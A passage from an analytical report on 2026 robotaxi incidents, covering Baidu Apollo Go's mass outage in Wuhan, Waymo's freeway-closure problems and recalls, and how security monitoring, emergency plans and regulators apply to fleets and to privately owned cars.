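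TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that analysts suspected a fault in cloud communication or in the software had triggered a "safe stop". They added that the designers may not have considered how a large-scale failure would affect traffic. EVMagz reports that customer-service staff also blamed the network, but the official investigation was still open. If the analysts are right, each car may have worked as designed. Drivers can go round one car stopped in its lane, but a hundred cars stopped on elevated roads can block the routes that recovery crews need.

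A VSOC that monitored cloud services would probably have detected this failure, because a hundred cars stopping or losing contact within minutes is an obvious pattern. It could not have determined immediately whether an attacker or a faulty server was responsible. A security centre could have helped more in this event than in the other three, by raising the alarm and by checking for an intruder before the restart.

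The emergency plan failed along with the technology, since passengers waited up to two hours and callers received no useful information. The restart is harder to judge because TechNode described a gradual return to service within two days, while Smy, in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*, reports that the authorities suspended Apollo Go during their investigation. These accounts may both be true if the suspension came later, which would mean that Baidu resumed service before the authorities were satisfied that it was safe.

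After Baidu's outage, China's industry ministry and other agencies stopped issuing new level 4 licences and required local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The pause prevented Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide from expanding, although neither had caused the outage. Robotaxi companies therefore have a commercial reason to share what they learn from such failures, even with rivals.

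### Waymo on freeways, November 2026

Waymo's cars caused a different problem in California in the autumn of 2026 by continuing to drive when they should have stopped. Several entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The company says no collisions or injuries resulted.

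Rivers reports that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by 30 November. For one of them, the company still had no fix and had to rely on restrictions while its engineers worked on one.

A security centre would probably have missed these events, because the cars were running approved software and driving past cones produces no security event. Telemetry could have shown a car inside a closed section, but only if Waymo had an up-to-date record of the closure. Otherwise, road workers and police officers at the scene were the most likely to notice. An emergency line that only handles requests to move stalled cars would be of limited use to them. The person who answers also needs the authority to keep the rest of the fleet away from that road.

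The immediate fault was in the driving software, but the restriction suited it. Pausing freeway driving removed the dangerous situation while Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. The DMV's power to restrict an operator by type of road is meant for cases like this. However, this was Waymo's second nationwide freeway pause of the year. The two pauses may have had different causes, but a company that has to pause twice should check whether its conditions for restarting were strict enough.

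### Privately owned cars

All of these companies ran their own fleets, with remote staff who could see individual cars, a central system for instructing the cars, and crews who could collect them. Makers of privately owned cars generally have none of these, so the lessons apply to them only in part.

A human driver makes some failures less dangerous. If a carmaker's servers fail, owners may lose their app and voice assistant, but they can still drive home. If a level 2 system switches off, the driver should already be watching the road. At level 3, the driver may be watching a film and needs time to take over.

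Contact with emergency services is also harder to organise for private cars than for robotaxis. A robotaxi company can train the police in each city where it operates, but a popular private car may be driven in any police district in the country, so its maker has to put the essential instructions online and in the car. The police will usually speak to the driver first.

Makers can still control some functions centrally. In California, the maker of a privately owned car at level 3 or above must block the driving system on public roads until the car has installed the available safety and map updates. Owners may postpone the updates, but must drive themselves until they are installed. The rule does not cover level 2 systems, which are far more common.

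If the cabin assistant's main model runs on a server, the maker can restrict it in every connected car within minutes, which makes it the closest equivalent to a robotaxi fleet. A playbook for a harmful assistant can therefore set early deadlines like those above. Deadlines for driving software have to be later because some cars will be offline.
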